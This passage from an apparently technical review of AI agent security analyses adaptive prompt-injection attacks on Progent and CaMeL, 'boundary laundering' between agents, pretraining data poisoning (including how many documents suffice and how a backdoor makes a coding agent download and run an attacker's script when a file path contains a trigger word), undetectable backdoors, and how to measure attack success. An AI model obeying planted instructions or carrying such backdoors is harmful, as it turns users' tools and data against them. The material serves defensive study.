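In Progent, a language model writes the rules from the user's request, and ordinary software enforces them. For the meeting notes, the initial rules might allow one email but could not specify the address, because nobody has read the notes yet. The model can update the rules after each tool result, which makes Progent more flexible than a fixed list but also lets an attacker try to deceive the model that writes the rules.

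### Adaptive tests of Progent and CaMeL

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues attacked this weak point. They wrote an injection that described the attacker's action as a harmless step the user had already authorised, hoping the rule-writing model would permit it. They tested it three times on eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo applications, using the small open model Qwen2.5-7B as both the agent and the rule writer.

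| Application | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent withstood the attack, but the test was weak. The researchers used a single handwritten template, without the repeated revision after failures that makes most adaptive attacks strong. The attack probably also did worse than the standard one because its gentler wording was less likely to make the agent act. The workspace results are not evidence about Progent, since the agent ignored those injections even without a defence. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed during the standard attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls.

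The attack that Ma and colleagues used does learn from its failures. Across five models, it succeeded 0.5% to 7.7% of the time against Progent and 0% to 1.8% of the time against CaMeL. To save money, they developed the attacks against a version of Progent that used a different model to write its rules than the version in the final test, so an attacker who could practise on the real system might do better.

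*APEX* reports a worse result for CaMeL. On 400 cases from another benchmark, an adaptive attack raised the success rate against CaMeL from 10.75% to 26.25%. The same attack succeeded 86.25% of the time with no defence, so CaMeL still stopped most attempts. The paper reports 0% for its own defence, and a team with a rival system has little reason to find the best settings for CaMeL. Even so, CaMeL's guarantee covers only the plan, and any other protection has to come from its policies.

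The most damaging evidence against Progent comes from non-adaptive attacks. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested 1,433 planted texts that change a detail of an action the user wants, such as the amount of a refund. These attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time without a defence and 15.4% with Progent. The researchers examined 116 harmful tool calls from two of the five models and found that Progent had blocked only eight. In the refund example, the agent was supposed to issue a refund, and none of Progent's rules linked the amount to the order record.

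CaMeL reduced the success rate of these attacks to 1.3%. But it completed only 13% of its ordinary tasks, so some of this protection may come from the agent taking few actions that an attacker could tamper with.

These defences may also be hard to adapt to other kinds of agent. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and a CaMeL-style control to agents that work through a command line, and found no clear reduction in attack success in nine of ten comparisons. It limits this conclusion to its own adaptations. A likely difficulty is that a single command-line tool can do almost anything, so permitting its use does little to limit what the agent can do.

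### What the checks miss

Every system that tracks sources depends on someone assigning the first labels correctly. Narisetty and colleagues report that in the deployed form of FIDES, data counts as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. Users are normally a trusted source, but a user may paste in a web page that contains an attack. Shkolnikov's design allows separate trust levels for a user's request and the text they paste. An instruction to send a file could then authorise the action if it was in the request, but not if it was in the pasted text. The software still has to distinguish the two, and a single chat box doesn't separate them.

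Information can also leak through the path that a program takes. Suppose a program sets `urgent` to "no" and changes it to "yes" if the notes contain a certain word. If the word is missing, the variable never changes, so CaMeL may leave it labelled as trusted even though its value reveals that the word is missing. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) discusses this flaw, along with a leak that arises because CaMeL retries after an error. Whether a step fails can reveal one yes-or-no fact about private data, and 14 such facts are enough to identify a four-digit PIN. CaMeL's developers had already demonstrated two working leaks of this general kind.

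An attacker can also influence which path the program takes. Suppose the plan is to pay an invoice if the notes mark it as approved and to query it otherwise. A false note can then trigger the payment. CaMeL prevents untrusted text from adding steps to the plan, but the text can still determine which of the existing steps run.

When a policy blocks something the user wants, CaMeL can ask the user to approve it. This helps only if the user reads the question. A user who is asked 30 times a day, nearly always about harmless actions, learns to click "yes" without reading. Progent's developers simulated a user who approves everything and reported that their adaptive attacks succeeded only about 0.5% to 4.2% of the time. Those attacks targeted the model that updates the rules, so the result is weak evidence about a system like CaMeL, in which the user's approval may be the last check on a false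 address.

Some attacks need no tool call. For example, a sentence planted in a document may lead the assistant to write a misleading summary that the user then acts on. CaMeL's developers explicitly left this problem out. Shkolnikov's system tries to reduce it by having the model rewrite each untrusted text as plain factual statements without commands. With the open model Gemma 4 26B, this step and a set of labels raised the share of attacks resisted from 27% to 94%. The share was 87% under adaptive attack. Shkolnikov presents these rates as measurements, unlike the proof about actions. The rewriting removes commands but can't detect false claims, so the system also tries to name the source, as in "according to a web page".

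### Groups of agents

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, with one lead agent that calls the others as tools. In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues tested such a group and found that it is not safe even if every agent uses CaMeL.

In their example, a user asks the lead agent to message Julie on Slack with a summary of all the job applicants. A database agent fetches the records, one of which contains a planted instruction to email everything to an outside address. The lead agent correctly treats the records as untrusted. It then messages the notification agent, "Send this summary to Julie", and includes the summary, which still contains the planted instruction. The notification agent treats the whole message as a request from its user, so its planner reads the instruction and adds a step that emails the data to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this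 boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted by passing from one agent to another.

They also proved that in any group with at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted data, some request will let that data influence a plan. The proof assumes that users can ask for ordinary sequences of steps, such as fetching something with one tool and passing it to another.

Their solution splits each message between agents into an instruction and tool data. The receiving planner can read the instruction, which may not contain anything that came from a tool. The data keeps its labels, and the planner can refer to it only by name. This is in effect a parameterised query for agents. The approach works because the message goes from one program to another, so its designers can give it a grammar.

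The researchers tested this on a version of AgentDojo with several agents, using 949 attack cases for each model and no policies on individual tool calls.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL with separate data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
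| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The 0.2% probably understates the danger of protecting each agent separately. The benchmark's attacks were fixed and not written to pass from one agent to another. Yet every attack that succeeded against the separately protected agents passed between them, so an attacker who designed attacks to do this would presumably succeed more often.

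On a second benchmark, involving industrial equipment, putting CaMeL in each agent reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and separating the data reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the reductions were 13.4 and 0.85 points. The design covers only groups in which each agent takes orders from a single superior. Agents that share a memory or talk to one another freely would need additional defenses.

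### When some of the agents are compromised

The resilience that DARPA wants from groups of agents resembles a problem that computer scientists have studied since around 1980 under the name of Byzantine agreement. The honest members of a group must reach the same decision while up to f members lie, possibly telling different lies to different members. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease showed that, with ordinary messages, this requires a group of n members where

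n ≥ 3f + 1.

Three agents are therefore not enough to withstand one liar. Suppose agent A tells B and C whether to pay an invoice, and the two then compare what they heard. B heard "pay", but C says that A told it "don't pay". Either A gave them different orders or C is lying, and B can't tell which. If C is lying, A is honest and B ought to pay. Since both cases look the same to B, it has to pay in both. By the same reasoning, an honest C that heard "don't pay" must not pay. So if A is the liar, B and C do opposite things. With a fourth agent, the three that receive the order can each follow the majority of the versions they have heard.

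Digital signatures reduce the number of agents required, because they let C prove what A told it. But a signature shows only who sent a message, not whether a planted document had deceived the sender.

Agreement also doesn't make a decision correct. If every agent reads the same false address in the meeting notes, they will all agree to use it. The theorem counts a deceived agent as one of the f liars, so the guarantee fails once more than f agents are deceived.

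Engineers usually choose f by assuming that faults are independent, which makes several at once unlikely. This assumption fails when the agents are copies of one model. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of deceiving any given agent. The table shows the chance that it deceives more agents than the group can tolerate.

| Agents | Deceived agents tolerated | Failure if deceptions are independent | Failure if all are deceived together |
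|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 1 | 5.2% | 10% |
| 7 | 2 | 2.6% | 10% |
| 10 | 3 | 1.3% | 10% |

Ten identical agents are no safer than one if they always succeed or fail together. Real copies fall somewhere between that and failing independently, because their answers vary from run to run. A group of different models should fail together less often, since most of the attacks that Jain and colleagues replayed on other models failed. But mixing models helps less if all the agents read the same document, because an attacker can put a separate attack for each model in it.

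## Poisoned training data and systems that keep learning

An attacker can also act before a model exists, by planting text where its developer will later collect training data. The attacker has to move first, usually knows little about how the developer will train the model, and may wait many months to find out whether the attack worked. The developer can inspect both the data and the finished model, but has to find a few hundred bad documents among billions.

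Poisoning can either degrade a model or plant a backdoor in it. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured degradation by training pairs of language models, one on clean text and one on text with a corrupted share ε. The poisoned models predicted clean text worse, and the damage grew roughly as a power of that share:

damage ≈ C × ε^a.

An attacker has to corrupt more of the training text to do more damage, and the developer can see that damage by testing the model on ordinary text. A backdoor doesn't show up in these tests because they don't contain its trigger. It can also require far less poisoned text, since the model has to learn only one association.

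*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much text an outsider could get into training data by posting comments on other people's websites. About 3.4% of the pages sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, had comment sections. Graf and colleagues replaced the comments in saved copies of those pages with their own text. Conversion to plain text preserved 71.9% of these insertions, and 5.5% of those then passed a developer's usual filters. The chance of getting text into the training data through any given page is therefore 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. Getting 250 documents in would take about 186,000 pages, of which only about 6,300 would have comment sections. These estimates treat every comment section as open to the attacker, so moderators and spam filters would increase the number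 of pages needed.

### Why 250 documents may be enough

The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), a study by Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The aim was to make the model output gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in a prompt.

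The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a typical 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model Souly and colleagues studied, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length they used. Under that assumption, models trained on more text would be harder to poison. But if an attacker needs only a fixed number of documents, such as 250, a larger training set gives the attacker more places to put them.

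The same pattern appeared when the researchers fine-tuned an existing chatbot to answer harmful requests that came with a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model has to go through a certain number of training steps that include poisoned examples. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution of the poison.

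Writing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, though, and a model with 13 billion weights is small compared with leading models. Souly and colleagues also did not train their pretrained models further to turn them into assistants, and that training might have removed the backdoor.

### From gibberish to commands

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a more dangerous behaviour and included the further training. They trained three models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then turned the models into command-line agents using only clean data. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run a script from the attacker's address. The attacker could change that script at any time.

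One trigger was a string of rare punctuation marks. The attacker would have to plant this string somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such paths could occur naturally on the company's computers, so the attacker would not need access again. The table shows how often the finished agents issued the command at least once in 32 attempts at the same request.

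| Weights | Trigger: file path | Trigger: rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The 92.7% rate makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is, because it counts any success in 32 attempts and is compatible with a success rate as low as 8% per attempt. But an agent in daily use may encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents almost never issued the command, and they performed as well as unpoisoned agents on ordinary tests.

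The poison in these tests consisted of plausible technical documents, such as changelogs and forum answers, which stated that the trigger called for the command. Sample conversations showing an agent obeying the trigger worked much less well, succeeding 3.2% of the time with the largest model and the file-path trigger. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training overwrites a habit of replying a certain way more easily than a belief about what a situation requires. The documents are also harder to filter out than fake conversations, because ordinary prose is harder to spot.

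The near-constant number of poisoned documents may not carry over to this behaviour. Using the rare string and the largest model, Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 0.0005% of the training text, or 2,500 documents, which is ten times as many as it took to produce gibberish. This installed only a weak backdoor, as the success rate fell from 20.0% to 1.4%, with one training run at each level. They did not try the file-path trigger with so little poison.

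It is also unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. Attack success rose with model size in this study, but Graf and colleagues found the opposite for poison that made a model favour one company over a rival. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. The results may differ because fine-tuning shifts a model's general preferences but does not correct its response to a trigger that never appears in the clean data. Neither study tested a model close to the size of the leading ones.

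Hu and colleagues think it is more practical to check an agent's commands before they run than to clean the training data. This attack has to end in a command, whatever the trigger is, so a rule against running downloaded scripts would stop it even if nobody found the backdoor.

### Splitting the data and voting

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gives classifiers a provable defence against poisoned training data. It divides the data into k parts, trains a separate model on each, and has the models vote on every new input. A fixed formula assigns each item to a part based only on the item's content, so inserting or removing an item changes one part and therefore at most one vote.

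Suppose the winning label has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂. Each vote that moves from the winner to the runner-up narrows the gap by two. The result therefore cannot change if the attacker inserts or removes no more than

(n₁ − n₂)/2

items, rounded down, apart from an adjustment for ties.

Suppose the data is split into 1,000 parts, and 700 models vote for "stop sign" and 200 for "speed limit". The gap is 500 votes, and 250 inserted items could bring both labels to 450. The vote therefore tolerates 250 insertions if ties go to "stop sign" and 249 if they go to "speed limit". Altering an existing item counts as one removal and one insertion, so the vote tolerates only about 125 alterations. Like the certificates for single inputs, this guarantee doesn't mean that the answer is right. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee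 also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data.

Splitting the training set leaves each model with very little data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, so 1,000 parts would give each model only 50. Levine and Feizi could guarantee the labels of at least half the test images against more than 500 inserted examples for handwritten digits, but against only nine for CIFAR-10. Other methods may not be able to do much better. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least n clean examples to learn, a training set of N examples can withstand only N/n poisoned ones, give or take a constant factor. Splitting and voting comes close to that limit when the models learn efficiently.

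This trade-off rules the method out for pretraining large language models. If a developer split 260 billion tokens into 1,000 parts, each part would have 260 million tokens, which is enough for a model with 13 million weights at the ratio of 20 tokens per weight that Souly and colleagues used. Voting among a thousand such models could not produce an answer that none of them was able to produce. The developer would also have to run all of them for every reply, and it isn't obvious how to count the votes, because two good replies rarely match word for word.

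### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Splitting the data also doesn't protect a customer who buys a finished model from a dishonest supplier. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. They prove that the company can plant a backdoor that lets it reverse the decision on any application by changing a few small details, and that under standard cryptographic assumptions the bank cannot practically detect the backdoor.

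Their first method uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a component to the classifier that checks for a valid signature hidden in, say, the last digits of the loan amount, and reverses the decision if it finds one. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one application on which the altered classifier differs from the original. No feasible amount of testing would therefore reveal the change, but someone who examined the weights might notice the extra component.

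The second method survives even a full inspection of the weights and training data, though Goldwasser and colleagues prove this only for some simple kinds of network. One kind computes many features of an input x, each of the form

cos(2π(g·x + b)),

where g and b are random, and learns only how much weight to give each feature. The company uses the agreed data and the agreed algorithm, but rigs the random numbers. It picks a secret vector s and draws each g so that g·s is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an application then shifts every cosine by half a turn. Since cos(t + π) = −cos t, every feature changes sign, and so does the decision. Telling the rigged numbers from honest ones would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

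Someone who only posts documents on the web does not control those random numbers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned examples cannot hide a backdoor this well. Training on those examples taught the model to recognise the trigger, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, no backdoor both worked and resisted reconstruction. The proof assumes that the defender has examples of the trigger, and getting them may be the hardest part in practice.

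A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody has seen. Suppose the correct answers follow a linear rule, so that f(x) = f(x + u) − f(u), in arithmetic that wraps round like a clock. To find f(x), the defender picks a random u, runs the suspect model on x + u and u instead of on x, and subtracts the second output from the first. Each of these two inputs is random on its own, so if the model is wrong on 1% of all inputs, the result is wrong at most 2% of the time, even if the attacker chose x. If the defender takes the majority of 11 such results, each with a new random u, it will be wrong less than once in 30 million times.

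The defender doesn't need to know anything about the backdoor, but has to know something about the correct answers, for example that they are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. Nobody has a rule like that for whether a borrower will repay a loan, let alone for what makes a good summary. Randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the input, requires the defender to know how large a change the trigger makes, and a dishonest supplier who expects the noise can design a trigger that makes a larger change. The customer could also provide the random numbers for training and demand proof that the supplier used them, but this works only if both sides have agreed on the exact training algorithm.

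### What TrojAI found

Most real backdoors are much cruder than these. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, spent several years trying to detect them through its TrojAI programme, which started in 2020. Research teams built detectors, which IARPA tested on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports the results.

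The teams settled on two approaches. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistical patterns in a model's weights. It is fast, but becomes much less effective as models grow. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It takes far more computing, but was arguably more successful. False alarms were a persistent problem, because clean models have weak spots too. If most of the cows in a classifier's training images are on grass, for instance, the classifier may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker could exploit this much like a planted trigger. Teams could weaken a backdoor once they had found it, but could not be sure they had removed it.

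The programme did little to test its detectors against adaptive attackers, and Reese and colleagues list adaptive triggers among topics for future work. The closest evidence concerns weak backdoors. In one round with large language models, the test included backdoored models only if each of their triggers worked more than 95% of the time. The best detectors from four teams distinguished these models from clean ones perfectly. The researchers then tried the same detectors on 12 models that had been excluded because their triggers worked less often. Results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. But in an earlier round with question-answering models, weak backdoors were only slightly harder to detect.

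Nobody had designed those 12 models to escape detection, so an attacker who tried to could probably do better. A weak backdoor may also be enough for the attacker if thousands of people use the model.

In another experiment, researchers trained probes to recognise when a known backdoor was active. When the poisoned examples placed the attacker's text directly after the trigger, the best probe ranked an active case above an inactive one 99.8% of the time on average. The figure was 86.5% when the text could come anywhere after the trigger, an arrangement that an attacker is free to choose.

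### Learning after release

If a system keeps learning after release, an attacker can submit poisoned data, see how the system changes and adjust the next batch. Attackers who poison pretraining data lack this feedback. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (2018) found that attacks designed around the order in which data arrive did significantly better than attacks that ignored it.

Suppose a bank's fraud alarm keeps an estimate L of a customer's normal daily spending and updates it every evening:

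new L = 0.9 × old L + 0.1 × today's spending.

The alarm goes off if the customer spends more than 20% above L. A thief who controls the account spends exactly 20% above L each day, which raises L by 2% a day. After 35 days L has doubled, and the alarm has never gone off.

If the alarm instead learned a single L from many customers, and the thief supplied only a tenth of the data, honest spending would keep pulling the estimate back, and it would settle about 2% above its true level. Slow poisoning is therefore most dangerous in systems that learn separately from each user, because the attacker may control all the data for one user.

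The direction of the poison also matters. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) distinguishes attackers who use their budget to shift the data consistently from those who only make it noisier. If nothing pulls the model back, a hundred one-unit pushes in the same direction move it 100 units, while a hundred in random directions typically move it about 10.

The bank could set off the alarm at 5% instead of 20%, but that would also catch customers whose rent has gone up. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) argues that a system facing a changing world cannot treat all unfamiliar data as an attack, since data that looks hostile today may be normal tomorrow. Comparing the current L with a copy from two months ago would show that it has doubled, but not whether the customer or a thief was responsible.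 To find that out, the bank needs information from outside the data stream, perhaps from a phone call to the customer.

Some systems learn one task after another and keep no examples from earlier ones. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) studies attackers who can poison only one task in the sequence. It points out that most standard defences assume that only a small fraction of the training data is poisoned. That assumption fails if the attacker supplies all the data for the latest task. Most earlier attacks were designed to make a system forget what it had learned, but *Catastrophic Learning* (2026) presents one that targets what the system will learn in future rounds. Defences are scarcer than attacks, and the recent ones mostly deal with backdoors.

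The surest way to undo a harmful update is to restore an earlier copy of the model and repeat the training since then without the bad data. To do this, the developer needs saved copies, a record of the data and a way to tell which data were bad. If the data were split among 1,000 separate models, removing one item would mean retraining only one of them. DARPA lists removing malicious data without full retraining among its open research problems.

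Further training on clean data is a less reliable remedy. Souly and colleagues taught a model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared, then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. In Hu and colleagues' largest agent, the file-path trigger worked at least once in 32 attempts on 92.0% of requests after the first stage of clean training, and on 92.7% after two more stages.

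Agents can also learn without changing their weights, by saving notes or installing skills, which are stored instructions for particular jobs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes how a harmful instruction could stay in an agent's memory for months until an ordinary-looking email activates it. Deleting a note is much easier than retraining a model, but the defender has to find every copy. Replacing the model leaves a malicious skill in place, and restoring a backup may bring back the poisoned memory.

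## Measuring robustness credibly

No number of failed attacks can prove a claim of complete robustness, which a single successful attack would disprove. Statistics can reduce the uncertainty, but only about attacks like those tested.

### What failed attacks can show

Suppose testers send an email assistant 300 malicious emails and none works. If each email has a chance p of working, all 300 fail with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this probability drops to 5%:

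(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.01.

If the true success rate were above 1%, 300 independent attempts would all fail less than one time in twenty. After n failures in a row, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is roughly 3/n, so it takes about 30,000 failures to show that fewer than one attack in 10,000 succeeds. Even a 1% success rate gives an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts an 87% chance of at least one success.

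The limit holds only if future attacks come from the same source as the 300. A thinking adversary can write an email that this source would never have produced, and the test puts no limit on that email's chance of working. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes a commissioned test of Anthropic's Claude Code in which 72 attack scenarios, run ten times each, never succeeded. One researcher's targeted attack then worked about 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample.

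If the 720 runs in the commissioned test were independent, the upper limit would be about 0.4%. But repeated runs of one scenario tend to end the same way. If they always did, the test would contain only 72 independent results, and the limit would be about 4%. Both limits are far below 60% because the researcher did not choose from those 72 scenarios.

### New attacks on the same agent

A US government test shows how much the choice of attacks matters. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes its tests of an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the simulated office AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers then developed new attacks for this model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time against the same agent. A developer who had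 published only the 11% would have made the agent look much more robust than it was.

Researchers can get a wider range of attacks by inviting the public. Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Security challenges in AI agent deployment*, report on a contest in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 agents to break their rules. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded. That is only about 3%, but in the researchers' follow-up tests, nearly every agent broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

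The security company Gray Swan turned attacks from the contest into the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, keeping those that had worked on several models. This selection makes the attacks stronger than typical ones. But nobody wrote them for models released later, so against those models they are weaker than what a determined attacker would prepare. The benchmark may therefore overstate or understate the danger to a new model.

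### The effect of repetition

On this benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Narisetty and colleagues wrongly attribute these rates to an adaptive attacker in coding tasks. In the model's system card, which reports its safety tests, Anthropic describes the test with one, ten and a hundred attempts as Gray Swan's benchmark for agents that use tools. The coding test was separate, and its success rates were much lower.

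If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.047)^k,

or 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured rates are lower, and the gap is largest at a hundred. The likely reason is that the test cases differ in difficulty. The easy cases fall early, and later attempts go mostly into the hard ones. Attempts that resemble one another would have a similar effect, since an idea that has failed once will probably fail again.

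Two models fit the figures well. In the simpler one, each attempt has a 7.46% chance of succeeding in 63% of cases and no chance in the rest. The other fits at least as well, and gives each attempt a 7.78% chance in 60% of cases and a 0.08% chance in the other 40%.

| Attempts | Measured | Equal chances | Some cases never fall | Some cases fall rarely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
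| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.0% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% | 63.1% |
| 1,000 | | 100% | 63.0% | 82.0% |

The two models are almost indistinguishable up to a hundred attempts, but at a thousand they differ by 19 percentage points. A test with a hundred attempts therefore can't show whether the cases that survive it are safe or would break with more attempts.

An attacker who learns can also exceed the equal-chances figure. In Jain and colleagues' contests, attackers won 11.4% of battles, but would have won less than 5% with fifteen independent rounds at the first round's success rate. In the US government test, by contrast, 25 repetitions raised the average success rate only from 57% to 80%, although three independent attempts at 57% would have raised it above 90%.

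The number of attempts also affects comparisons between models. Bathgate, in *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner*, gives GPT-5.1's failure rate on the same benchmark as 12.6% for one attempt and 87.8% for a hundred. These are 2.7 and 1.4 times Opus 4.5's rates, respectively, so a company could report whichever ratio suited it.

### Attack rates for recent models

Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 in coding and computer use (operating a computer through its screen) with Shade, an adaptive attacker from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and human help. The table also includes computer-use results for the next version, Claude Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat took from the model's February 2026 system card. "Extended" means the model reasoned at length before acting.

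| Model and task | Thinking | Added safeguards | 1 attempt | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, coding | Extended | No | 0.3% | 10.0% |
| Opus 4.5, coding | Standard | No | 0.7% | 17.5% |
| Opus 4.5, computer use | Extended | Yes or no | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Opus 4.5, computer use | Standard | No | 0.71% | 28.6% |
| Opus 4.5, computer use | Standard | Yes | 0.32% | 14.3% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | Extended | No | 17.8% | 78.6% |
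| Opus 4.6, computer use | Extended | Yes | | 57.1% |

The percentages for computer use at 200 attempts are all multiples of one fourteenth, so the test probably had only 14 cases. If so, the 0.0% for Opus 4.5 means that no attack succeeded in any of the 14 cases, and the 95% upper confidence limit on the attack success rate is about 19%. Anthropic concluded that the model had "fully saturated this benchmark" and that stronger attacks were needed. Such a small test is also noisy. When Anthropic added safeguards to an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking, the success rate at 200 attempts rose from 85.7% to 92.9%, probably because attacks succeeded in 13 cases instead of 12.

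Opus 4.6 resisted attacks far less well than Opus 4.5 in computer use with extended thinking. The newer model may have been easier to deceive, or Anthropic may have built the stronger attacks it had promised. Testers would have to run the old model against the new attacker as well to find out which. In coding, Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attack attempts without added safeguards.

Anthropic measured browser agents differently. An adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each simulated web environment, and Anthropic counted successes as a share of the attacks the model encountered, because models take different routes through a website. Anthropic's page about prompt injection defences reports a rate for Opus 4.5 of 8.0% without safeguards and 1.4% with its improved safeguards. These figures are not comparable with those in the 200-attempt column. A rate of 1.4% could come from repeated successes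 in a few environments or a single success in most of them.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on the browser agent of Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. The true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3% (the 95% upper limit), so "solved" is too strong even for attacks of the same kind. In a separate Gray Swan test with 15 attempts, the success rate was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. Both rates come from the same test, so they are better evidence of progress than the figures for Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

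OpenAI reports robustness instead of attack success. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% against direct injections and 97.13% against ones planted in outside material. The second score means a failure rate of 2.87%. If that is the chance of failure on each independent attempt, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 24 tries. If it is the rate after many attempts, the model is much more robust. Without the number of attempts and a description of the attacker, nobody can rank this failure rate against Opus 5's 2.0%.

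The security company PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach*, which tests agents on business tasks, is the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, a version of Google's Gemini 4. These successes show that the model isn't immune, but they don't give a success rate comparable with Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

None of these figures applies to Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, and the jump between Opus 4.5 and 4.6 is a good reason not to carry a rate over from an earlier version. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so a jailbreak rate for one could be badly wrong for the other even though they share a version number.

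### Mistakes by the judge

Large tests produce too many replies for people to read, so a program usually decides whether each attack worked. Let s be the share of real successes that this judge recognises, and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Then

measured rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate).

If 1% of attacks truly succeed, and the judge detects s = 95% of successes but wrongly counts f = 2% of failed attempts as successes, the measured rate is 2.9%, and two thirds of the counted successes are false. This share grows as the model becomes more resistant to attack. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of a false success. If the judge wrongly counts 0.5% of failed attempts as successes, independently each time, 200 failed attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

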